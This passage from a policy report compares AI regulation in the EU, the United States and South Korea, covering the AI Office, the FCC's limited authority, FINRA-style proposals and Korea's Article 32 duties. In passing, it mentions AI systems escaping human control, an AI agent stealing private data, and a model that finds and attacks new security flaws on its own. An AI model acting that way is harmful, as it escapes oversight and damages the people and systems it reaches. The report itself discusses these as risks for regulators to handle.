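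Pay makes recruitment harder because the Commission uses the EU's common salary grades and cannot raise its offers to attract specialists as a developer can. It also normally hires only EU citizens, which excludes most American and British researchers, and it has filled technical posts with contract agents, whose jobs are usually temporary. The Omnibus calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise and requires adequate resources for the Office. Both provisions are subject to the EU's budget procedure, so they do not guarantee any posts.

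The scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts who advise the Office and national authorities, makes up for some of this. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer when the panel needs it for its work. The Commission can also appoint panel members, without a new selection procedure, to test a model. The panel lets the Office consult a specialist in, say, dangerous viruses without employing one all year. It is less useful for following a large developer from week to week, which requires people who know the company and its earlier answers.

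### Inside the Commission

The AI Office has no legal independence. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, call it a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in its daily work but belongs to the Commission's department for digital policy. But the Commission expects national market surveillance authorities to be independent and impartial.

The Commission has other interests that may conflict with enforcing the AI Act. It also promotes European AI, proposes changes to the Act and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate law on digital competition, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". If an official had a strong case against an American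 AI developer, colleagues might want to delay it until a trade dispute was over. Anton Leicht, a critic of the EU's approach, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile, according to Schwab and colleagues.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues attribute the Office's position mainly to the need for coordination and coherent policy. The Commission already enforces competition and platform law, so the AI Office can draw on its lawyers and experience with large cases. A small separate agency would be easier for a government or a company to intimidate, and it would still need the EU institutions to approve its budget. The Google fine shows that the Commission will sometimes punish an American company despite the risk of retaliation.

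These are good reasons to keep a close connection with the Commission, but they don't resolve the concern about delay. The courts can review a fine and the Office has to publish its decisions about AI systems, but neither safeguard helps if officials never open a case. An alert from the scientific panel gives some protection because the experts do not work for the Commission, though the Office can still decide not to act on it.

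### The record on platforms

The Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms since August 2023. It opened its first case against X on 18 December 2023 and sent X preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025, almost two years after the case began, it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the law.

The Commission fined X for misleading "verified" badges, a poor public database of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. It had also been investigating how X handled illegal content, but the decision did not settle that part of the case. The visible failings were easier to prove than inadequate precautions, as with Ofcom's age checks, and the most important duties for frontier models are about precautions.

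The Commission can be much quicker when a company gives way. In April 2024 TikTok was offering users in France and Spain rewards for watching videos on its TikTok Lite app. The Commission opened a case on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later and then promised not to bring them back. The Commission made that promise legally binding on 5 August, ending the case after 105 days without a fine. A case against the shopping site AliExpress, opened in March 2024, took 15 months to produce binding commitments.

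The Commission opened its Grok case on 26 January 2026 to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU, including the spread of sexualised images. It also widened its 2023 case to cover X's use of Grok to choose which posts people see. Earlier in January, it had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. Like Ofcom's case, these proceedings concerned X, not the standalone chatbot, because the Digital Services Act is also a law about platforms.

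These cases don't suggest that a central body is faster. Ofcom opened its Grok case two weeks before the Commission did, and it took 13 months to fine the suicide forum, while the Commission took almost 24 to fine X. But the forum was much smaller than X, and Ofcom's case against X has also been slow. Large companies with many lawyers seem to slow down both kinds of regulator.

The Commission has been firmer with the largest companies than national regulators have. Its fine on X was about fifteen times the total of Ofcom's online safety fines up to October 2026, and the Bundesnetzagentur imposed none on platforms in 2025. This is partly because EU law reserves the biggest cases for the Commission, so the German agency could not bring them. The size of the EU market also gives the Commission a threat that no single country can match. The AI Office would have the same advantage over a central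 regulator in a small country.

The AI Office may not be able to repeat this record. Christoph points out that the Commission's platform team had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. A two-year investigation would also be far too slow for a dangerous model, which the developer would probably have replaced by then. TikTok Lite is the more encouraging precedent, because the threat of an urgent order worked within two days, but officials could see that problem by opening the app. To make the same threat about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, the AI Office would first need test results that it could defend in court.

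## United States: the Federal Communications Commission and proposals for a new AI regulator

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Office, and as of early December 2026 it had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Several states have passed AI laws of their own, and President Trump wants the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to help override some of them. The main federal plan for the FCC is therefore to use it to limit AI rules. Lawyers on both sides of the debate doubt that the FCC has the power to override state AI laws. Others want Congress to create a new digital agency, or an industry body under federal supervision.

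### What the Communications Act covers

The FCC's powers come mainly from the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress overhauled in 1996. The Act lets the FCC license broadcasters and other users of radio spectrum, approve devices that emit radio signals, and set detailed rules for companies that provide "telecommunications services". These services carry a customer's messages without changing them, as ordinary phone service does.

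The Act gives the FCC much less power over an "information service". *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, a legal analysis by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quotes the definition, which covers "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" information and making it available "via telecommunications". A chatbot generates and transforms information, so it is much closer to an information service than to a phone line.

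The FCC can sometimes regulate matters just outside its main powers if it needs to do so to carry out a task that Congress gave it. It has used this power, called ancillary authority, to override state regulation of internet phone services. But when the FCC required copy protection in television sets, a federal appeals court ruled that its power did not extend to what happens before or after a transmission. A developer trains a model before anyone transmits its answers, so this precedent makes it hard for the FCC to claim power over training.

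The FCC has more control over devices, because most equipment with a radio needs its approval. Schenck (2026) notes in *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition* that the agency has recently used this control against drones, routers and robot vacuums. But people mostly use AI models on phones and computers that already have approval, and approving a phone does not involve testing the models its owner might use.

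### AI voices in robocalls

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in an AI-generated version of President Joe Biden's voice. The call suggested that they skip the state's primary election and "save" their votes for November, according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most automated calls to mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to receive them. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that a voice generated by AI is "artificial". This was a small legal step because Congress had already regulated the calls, and the FCC only had to decide whether an existing word covered a new way of making them.

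The FCC fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million for disguising the number they came from. The phone company that carried them paid $1 million to settle a case over failing to verify the number properly. The FCC took no action against the company whose software had cloned Biden's voice. If the consultant had put the same recording on social media, the FCC would have had no clear power over him. In both cases, a general-purpose model can write the script and produce the voice, and its developer is outside the FCC's authority.

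The Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked the FCC to relax this rule by letting political callers use AI or prerecorded voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. The group's president argues that the Constitution protects a conversation with a voter at least as much as the automated delivery messages that companies may already send. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, expects "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" if the FCC agrees. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

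### What net neutrality means for AI

The dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, shows how a court might respond if the FCC claimed wider power over AI. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service so that it could impose net neutrality. A Republican majority reversed the classification in an order that took effect in 2018, and a Democratic majority restored it in 2024.

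Such reversals were possible because of Chevron deference, a doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Appeals courts upheld the 2015 classification and later upheld the opposite one. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. In January 2025, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided that broadband is an information service and threw out the 2024 rules.

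Public Knowledge argues that this decision puts AI even further from the FCC's authority. An information service has to reach people "via telecommunications", and if broadband is no longer telecommunications, a chatbot may not even be an information service. The argument is technical, and a court might not accept it. Even so, the FCC will have great difficulty imposing safety tests on a company that merely uses the network if it cannot impose net neutrality on the companies that run it.

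Bullock (2025) identifies another obstacle in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. The Communications Act gives no such permission for AI.

### The plan to override state AI laws

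Congress can override, or "preempt", state law. A federal agency can do so too, but only within the field that Congress has given it to regulate. The FCC's 2018 order gave up most of its authority over broadband and also tried to stop states from making their own rules. Courts ruled that the FCC could not preempt the states in a field where it had no power itself.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the FCC to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work. Brendan Carr, the FCC's Republican chairman, suggested that Section 253 of the Communications Act might let the agency act against state laws that block "modern infrastructure", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*. Section 253 protects companies' ability to provide a "telecommunications service", a much narrower category.

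That September the FCC opened an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. It asked about state and local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI", and whether it should strike laws down without waiting for a company to complain. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that industry groups urged the FCC to read Section 253 broadly, arguing that state AI rules could interfere with telecommunications services. A phone company that uses AI to route calls or detect faults might be able to make that case, but it would cover only that use of AI and would not help a developer that objects to publishing its safety plans.

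State attorneys general, including those of Tennessee and Utah, filed objections with the FCC (California Attorney General's copy of the comments). In a passage quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, they wrote that the FCC had never suggested that Section 253 covered decisions made by software. If it did, they argued, the FCC's job would extend to every industry that uses software, including driverless cars and legal work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and two other organisations also filed objections, arguing that Congress had never given the FCC this power and that removing state safeguards would be unwise and unpopular. Commissioner Gomez called the legal theory "dubious at best", according to the law blog Regulatory Oversight.

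On 11 December 2025 Trump went further by signing *Executive Order 14365* (White House, 2025). An executive order cannot override state laws, but it can direct federal agencies, and this one told the FCC to open a proceeding on a possible national "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. The next day Carr announced that the FCC would do so, according to Roy's *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (2025). FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reported that Carr later told Congress the commission was "open-minded on where that goes".

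The FCC does not appear to have opened this proceeding. Its deadline was set for 90 days after the Commerce Department published a list of "onerous" state AI laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Commerce was due to publish the list by 11 March 2026 but had not announced one by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the main federal attempts of the previous year as an executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed statement by another agency.

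If the FCC adopts a standard, it will probably lose in court. Bullock reports that nearly all experts agree the Communications Act gives the agency no authority to regulate AI. One of them, Lawrence Spiwak, considers it "highly unlikely" that the FCC will succeed. His view carries particular weight because he strongly supports overriding state laws.

### What would replace the state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are two of the laws most at risk. They require developers of the most capable models to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, and are among the few binding American rules aimed at frontier risks. Bullock considers SB 53 a light burden because every frontier developer already publishes such protocols.

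The executive order only outlines a replacement for the state laws. The FCC would consider what developers should report and disclose, within a national policy meant to be "minimally burdensome". The order does not specify which incidents a developer would have to report, how soon, or who would verify its disclosures. A federal standard could closely resemble California's, or it could require only a short public statement. If the FCC instead used Section 253, nothing would replace the state laws, because that section only removes obstacles to telecommunications services.

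The plan could also backfire on its supporters. The FCC can preempt state AI laws only if it has the power to regulate AI. If a court agreed that it has that power, a future chairman from the other party could use it to impose much stricter rules on developers.

A single national standard has advantages. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said that states could define AI products differently, which would hurt small companies most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, agreed that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he wants states to keep control over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. These are arguments for Congress to pass a law, and they do not give the FCC a power it lacks.

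### The other federal routes

The executive order's threat to withhold money may affect states more than anything the FCC does. The order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband programme, and Bullock cites an estimate that this part exceeds $21 billion. Small rural states need the money more than California does, so the threat could discourage them from passing AI laws even if a court eventually ruled the condition illegal.

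The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, voted in July 2026 to seek comment on a policy statement about AI. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), a developer could face legal trouble if it altered a model's outputs to comply with a state law without clearly disclosing the change. The proposed statement treats a law like Colorado's, which was aimed at discrimination by AI, as invalid where it conflicts with federal rules. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Bullock had earlier argued that Colorado's law banned only discrimination that was already illegal, and that a company does not deceive customers if it discloses the change to them.

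In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's AI law, the governor signed a weaker replacement before a court had decided the case. Federal pressure can therefore change a state's law even if the legal theory behind the pressure is doubtful, although this law also had critics within Colorado, including the governor.

Congress could settle the question with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws and protect children. Fiefia objects to the bill's three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones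 in place. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, also wants federal law to build on the strongest state protections. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the chances of floor preemption passing there.

### The FCC's staff and fining power

The FCC employed roughly 1,400 to 1,500 people in the early 2020s, slightly fewer than Ofcom has now. Its Office of Engineering and Technology has radio engineers and a laboratory in Maryland that tests whether devices keep to their frequencies. That technical expertise would not help anyone judge whether an AI model can plan a cyberattack. The federal government's specialists in testing models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, so the United States has separated this expertise from regulation, much as Britain has.

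In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC in a challenge to its power to fine companies, according to Bode, who writes for the technology site Techdirt. The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million in 2024 for selling access to customers' location data. The companies argued that the FCC's procedure for imposing fines denied them their right to a jury trial. If they had won, the FCC would have had trouble fining any company.

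Even after the ruling, the FCC has little power to deter an AI developer. Under the Communications Act, it must generally warn a company that holds no FCC licence, and can fine the company only if the conduct is then repeated. For companies that are neither broadcasters nor telecoms carriers, the maximum fine is roughly $25,000 for each violation or each day of a continuing violation, and the total for a continuing violation is capped at less than $200,000. Ofcom, by comparison, can fine a large platform up to 10 per cent of its revenue. Congress would have to change both the FCC's remit and its penalties before the agency could supervise frontier developers.

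### The dispute over its independence

Congress designed the FCC to be partly independent of the president. The commission has five seats, and no more than three may go to members of one party. But the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove the heads of such agencies at will. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr had already told senators in December 2025 that the FCC was not an independent agency, and the FCC had removed the word "independent" from the description on its website.

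Critics accuse Carr of using the FCC against broadcasters that Trump dislikes. The Associated Press story published by ABC News describes a review of the licences of several ABC-owned local stations, years ahead of schedule. The company sued, calling the review unconstitutional and a retaliation for what its stations broadcast. In November 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from the FCC about its investigations of broadcasters, which he believes have chilled free speech (Law360's *Sen. Blumenthal Demands FCC Response To Inquiries*). Carr maintains that broadcasters must serve the public interest in return for using public airwaves.

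The dispute matters for AI because millions of people discuss politics with chatbots. A regulator that could delay a model's release over a cyberattack risk could also delay it, or hint that it might, because the president disliked the model's answers about him. The president could put similar pressure on any new agency whose leaders he can dismiss, but the FCC's reputation would make AI companies and half of Congress suspicious of its motives from the start.

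### A new digital agency

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, favoured a specialised AI body over his old agency in his 2023 Brookings article. In 2020 he, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman had proposed a "digital platform agency". His main reason is that Congress created the older agencies for industries that changed slowly, and the detailed rules they write are soon out of date in a digital market. He would have the new agency identify a risk, bring companies and outside experts together to draft a code of conduct, and then approve and enforce the code.

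Mark MacCarthy, a scholar of technology policy, argued for a specialised agency in his 2023 book *Regulating Digital Industries*. He wants it to handle competition, privacy and content moderation together because these aims can conflict. For instance, requiring a social network to share data with its rivals may help competition but harm users' privacy. Separate agencies might each pursue their own aim and give companies contradictory orders.

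Both men designed their agencies mainly for platforms. Such an agency would have more suitable staff than the FCC, but it would still need explicit power over developers and a way to test models. Ofcom's difficulties with the standalone Grok show the risk of defining a regulator's field by the services that are popular at the time. In 2023 Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch tried to avoid this problem by extending their bill for a digital platform commission to services whose content comes mainly from algorithms. Congress did not pass it, and the idea has received much less attention in 2026 than a proposal from finance.

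### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and can change them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how this arrangement could apply to the most capable AI models and traces the idea's rapid progress.

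Google proposed such a body in June 2026 and called it a "FARO". In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version, a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. He wanted it to start work before the end of the year, and envisaged winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, on its board. Both proposals would cover foreign models too. In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' test results.

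Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. The government had recently been improvising. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. These cases show that the federal government can stop a frontier model without the FCC, but developers could not know in advance what the government would accept.

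Thomas chooses an industry body for mostly practical reasons. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay. A hundred such engineers would cost $100 million, more than Britain's AI Security Institute received for all its work in 2025. An industry body could pay these salaries, and it could update its rules faster than an agency. He would fund the body through a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that it would not depend on Congress or on any one developer.

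His plan would require any company to join the body if it had a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for extra duties. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 500 billion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if the developer used them only internally. The body would therefore have power over internal use. The planned British rules for chatbots do not provide this power, and it is debatable whether the EU's AI Act does.

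One risk is that the largest developers would write rules to suit themselves. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board and require both independent and industry members to approve each new independent member. FINRA's board already has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. The government supervisor could ask the body for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. It could also penalise the body for failing to enforce its rules.

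Thomas rejected the FCC as the supervisor, along with the FTC, because of its "political baggage" and a culture he thinks unsuited to AI. He also doubts that the SEC, which Bessent's plan would use, has the technical knowledge or security clearances to assess cyber and biological threats. He would build the supervisor out of CAISI. Since the president can now control any agency, Thomas relies for independence on the private board, whose members could be removed only by the board itself.

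The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that frontier risks are real and that existing institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them. But it doubts that an AI version of FINRA would stay fast or private for long. The SEC originally left most decisions to the stock exchanges and kept its own powers in reserve. Self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions.

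Under the US Constitution, Congress cannot simply hand the power to punish companies to a private body, so a public agency has to supervise that body's decisions. In a recent case, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that could block a model worth billions of dollars would face similar lawsuits. Each layer of review would make the process fairer but reduce the speed that was the reason for creating the body.

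Cato would instead create several private evaluation bodies under existing agencies. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would decide which models need testing and set minimum standards, while government agencies would keep the power to compel disclosure or block a release. Each agency could then work in a field it knows, but the plan would bring back a weakness of the sectoral model. No existing agency specialises in AI systems that escape human control, and two bodies might each find a model acceptable without noticing how its abilities combine.

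Congress has not created a body of either kind. In September, Trump announced an "AI Force" under an AI czar (Hearn, 2026, *Trump, Carr Tell AI Policy Alarmists and Doomsayers*). By late October, a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was working on the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Until Congress acts, states can use their own laws, as California has done by suing OpenAI over the July 2026 break-ins.

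Thomas thinks the president could start an industry body without Congress by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the body's standards. That would give developers a strong reason to join, but the body could not stop a company willing to lose government business from releasing a dangerous model.

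## South Korea and Singapore: communications authorities with an AI mandate

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs telecoms policy, has administered a general law on AI since January 2026. In Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, writes the country's main guidance on AI. Both governments have given a communications authority a wider AI role than Britain or the United States has. The Korean ministry can give orders to the developers of the most capable models but can impose only small fines on them. IMDA has produced testing software and detailed advice, but companies do not have to use either.

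Both countries depend on foreign models. According to Schwab and colleagues, who relied on published estimates, no developer based in either country had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model by 30 July 2026. Neither authority can threaten foreign developers with the loss of a licence, because those developers do not need one to train a model or sell access to it.

### Korea's Framework Act

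South Korea's National Assembly passed the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, usually called the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The Act left many details to an Enforcement Decree. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to a timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology closes consultation*, and both the Act and the decree took effect the next day.

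The law firm Shin & Kim says the Act covers companies that develop and provide AI and those that build products with someone else's AI. Another firm, Baker Botts, notes that the Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. A developer in California can therefore have duties in Korea because of the model it trained, whereas the British Online Safety Act would impose duties on it only if it also ran a certain kind of service.

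Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output. For "high-impact" AI, Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists duties such as planning how to protect users, providing human oversight and keeping records of safety measures. Companies must also make an effort to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they put such AI into a product. The most capable models have separate safety duties under Article 32. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall into both groups, as a hospital's diagnostic tool built on a frontier model might.

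The high-impact fields listed in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government applies this broad list narrowly. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the government counts only fully automated systems as high-impact and considers that no domestic service yet qualifies, though highly autonomous cars might in future.

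Suppose the rejected applicant in Bremen had applied for a job in Busan. Hiring is on the Korean list, but if a manager looked at the software's ranking before turning her down, the tool would probably not count as high-impact. The ministry would have little to investigate, while the Bundesnetzagentur could test the software and order changes.

### Three conditions for the most capable models

Article 32 applies only to AI that meets all of the following conditions, as set out in BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a submission from a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft:

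1. *Computing power.* The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
2. *State of the art.* The company built and operates it with the most advanced AI technology.
3. *Severity.* It could do serious harm, on a wide scale, to people's lives, bodily safety or basic rights.

The threshold for computing power is ten times the EU's and matches the figure in California's law. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

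6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

A model trained with five times the EU's compute threshold reaches only half of Korea's. EU law presumes that this model carries systemic risk and imposes extra duties. In Korea, the same model falls outside Article 32, even if tests show that it can help someone attack a power grid.

| Operations used in training | EU AI Act | Article 32 in Korea |
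|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | Basic duties for general-purpose models | Does not apply |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | Does not apply |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Presumption of systemic risk | Applies if the model is also state of the art and poses a severe enough risk |

The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold if the model is capable enough. The Korean ministry cannot, because a model has to meet all three conditions. This difference will matter more as developers get the same abilities from less computation.

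The "state of the art" condition could also exempt models from the duties over time. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations might be among the world's best in 2026 but well behind by 2028. It could then fall outside Article 32, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker and many more companies might have built products on it.

In September 2025, when the decree was still a draft, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad met the computing standard, though the government expected some to do so soon. A high threshold lets a ministry with few specialists concentrate on a handful of companies. But the severity condition is awkward because someone has to know roughly what a model can do before they can tell whether its developer has a duty to find out.

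### Who is responsible after fine-tuning

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a draft notice on how companies must carry out their Article 32 duties. Under the draft, a company that "substantially" modifies a model and thereby brings it into the class takes on all the duties. Computation used for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) counts towards the total.

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a Korean company trains it further with another 3 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. If the modification is substantial and the model meets the other two conditions, the Korean company has to assess risks from the model's whole life, including training it had no part in. The American developer has no duties under Article 32, because its own version stays below the threshold. BSA objects that the company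 that knows least about the model would have to do all the work, and the objection seems right.

But the problem will probably be rare. Fine-tuning a model of 500 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.003 per cent of the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning would therefore push a model over the threshold only if it was already very close. A notice requiring the original developer to hand over its test results would deal with most of the remaining cases.

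BSA also complains that the draft does not make clear whether the duties apply to models or to the systems built on them. It wants the duties to apply to models, since the threshold is based on training. Applying them to models would also suit frontier risks.

### Reporting incidents

A developer covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of its AI, set up a system to monitor and handle safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. Among the twenty jurisdictions they studied, however, Schwab and colleagues found a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models only in the EU. A developer could in principle base much of the risk assessment required by Korean law on documents and its own judgement, without the tests that the EU requires.

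The draft notice would require companies to tell the ministry about a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. They would have to report on their initial response within seven days of that first report, and on the cause, the harm and plans to prevent a repeat within 15 days. An earlier draft described by Baker Botts allowed seven days for a serious incident. California allows 15 days unless people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

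BSA considers the Korean deadlines too short for a proper investigation. This is a fair objection to the deadline for the final report, since a company may need more than two weeks to find out why a model behaved as it did. It is less persuasive for the first report. The ministry needs to know the same day if a model is attacking hospital computers, and at that stage the company only has to say that something has happened.

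BSA also worries about the definition of an incident, which includes any case where AI infringes someone's fundamental rights because of a malfunction "or a similar cause". The Korean constitution protects property, privacy and equality as well as life, so companies might feel obliged to report trivial errors. But this broad definition could also make it reportable when an AI agent steals private data, even if nobody is hurt. A near miss, where the agent gets into a system but does no harm, would probably still go unreported.

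### Orders, fines and the grace period

If the ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it demand documents from a company and inspect the company's premises. It does not give the ministry anything like the European Commission's detailed powers to run a developer's model and see its parameters. Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry can skip an investigation if it already has enough evidence, or if it thinks someone has complained for personal gain or to obstruct officials.

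The minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach. According to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, a company can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, if it ignores such an order, fails to tell users about its AI or fails to appoint a required representative in Korea. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) adds that a company that breaks the rules on high-impact AI can be fined only if it then disobeys an order.

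A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million under the EU's AI Act, about 30,000 times the Korean maximum. Korea can fine technology companies much more heavily under other laws. In 2023 its communications regulator proposed fining Google and Apple a total of 68 billion won over how they made app developers take payments. The maximum AI fine is low even by Korean standards, and a large developer would lose more from a short product delay.

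The requirement to appoint a Korean representative may be more useful. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* summarises a draft of the decree, which would apply this requirement to foreign companies with total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won or an average of a million daily users in Korea. Ofcom has struggled to find anyone who will answer for some foreign websites. The Korean requirement would give the ministry someone to deal with at the largest AI companies, though not at a small developer that publishes its model for download.

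The ministry will not impose fines for at least a year, and Asia News Network reports that officials may extend this grace period. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* ("AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act a reference case for global regulation") (Sim [심], 2026) describes a first year devoted to guidance and settling in the new rules instead of punishment. This approach is reasonable for a law whose decree came one day before the law took effect. It also means nobody yet knows how the ministry would handle a developer that refused to cooperate.

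By November 2026 lawyers were still asking who had which duties. Kim (김, 2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* ("How far does high-impact AI extend?"), reports criticism that the law lacks adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when AI acts on its own and causes an accident. In June, according to DigitalToday, Jeong Se-jin of the law firm Lee & Ko had raised a related problem with the country's cybersecurity rules. Those rules assume defenders can block known threats, and work poorly against a model such as Anthropic's Mythos that finds new flaws and attacks them on its own.

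### A ministry that also promotes AI

The Act is as much an industrial policy as a safety law. In the table of contents from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the chapter on developing AI and its industry has 17 articles, and the chapter on ethics and trust has ten. The first amendments continued in this direction. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a summary of the decree changes planned for July, describes a new system for identifying AI products that public bodies should consider first when they buy, and support for people with poor access to AI, including farmers and job seekers. Businesses were still worried about the criteria for high-impact AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) ("Half a year of the AI Basic Act").

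Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, wants Korea to have its own frontier model. Park (박, 2026), in *AI 속도조절 'No'* ("'No' to slowing AI"), quotes him calling for pressing the accelerator boldly in research and industry, with brakes that work when there is danger. He argued that a leading country can slow down but one that is catching up cannot. Lee (이, 2026), in *종일 프런티어AI 공방* ("All-day battle over frontier AI"), reports that members of the National Assembly questioned him all day in October about the origins of the state's frontier AI project, which he defended as a national strategic asset.

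If the project succeeds, the ministry may have to decide whether a model it helped to create poses a severe risk, and whether to hold it back. The European Commission has a similar conflict of interest because it promotes European AI, but most of the frontier developers it supervises are American. The ministry can require safety tests as a condition of its funding, without waiting for an incident, but an outside body would be a more credible judge of the results.

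### The safety institute and the other regulators

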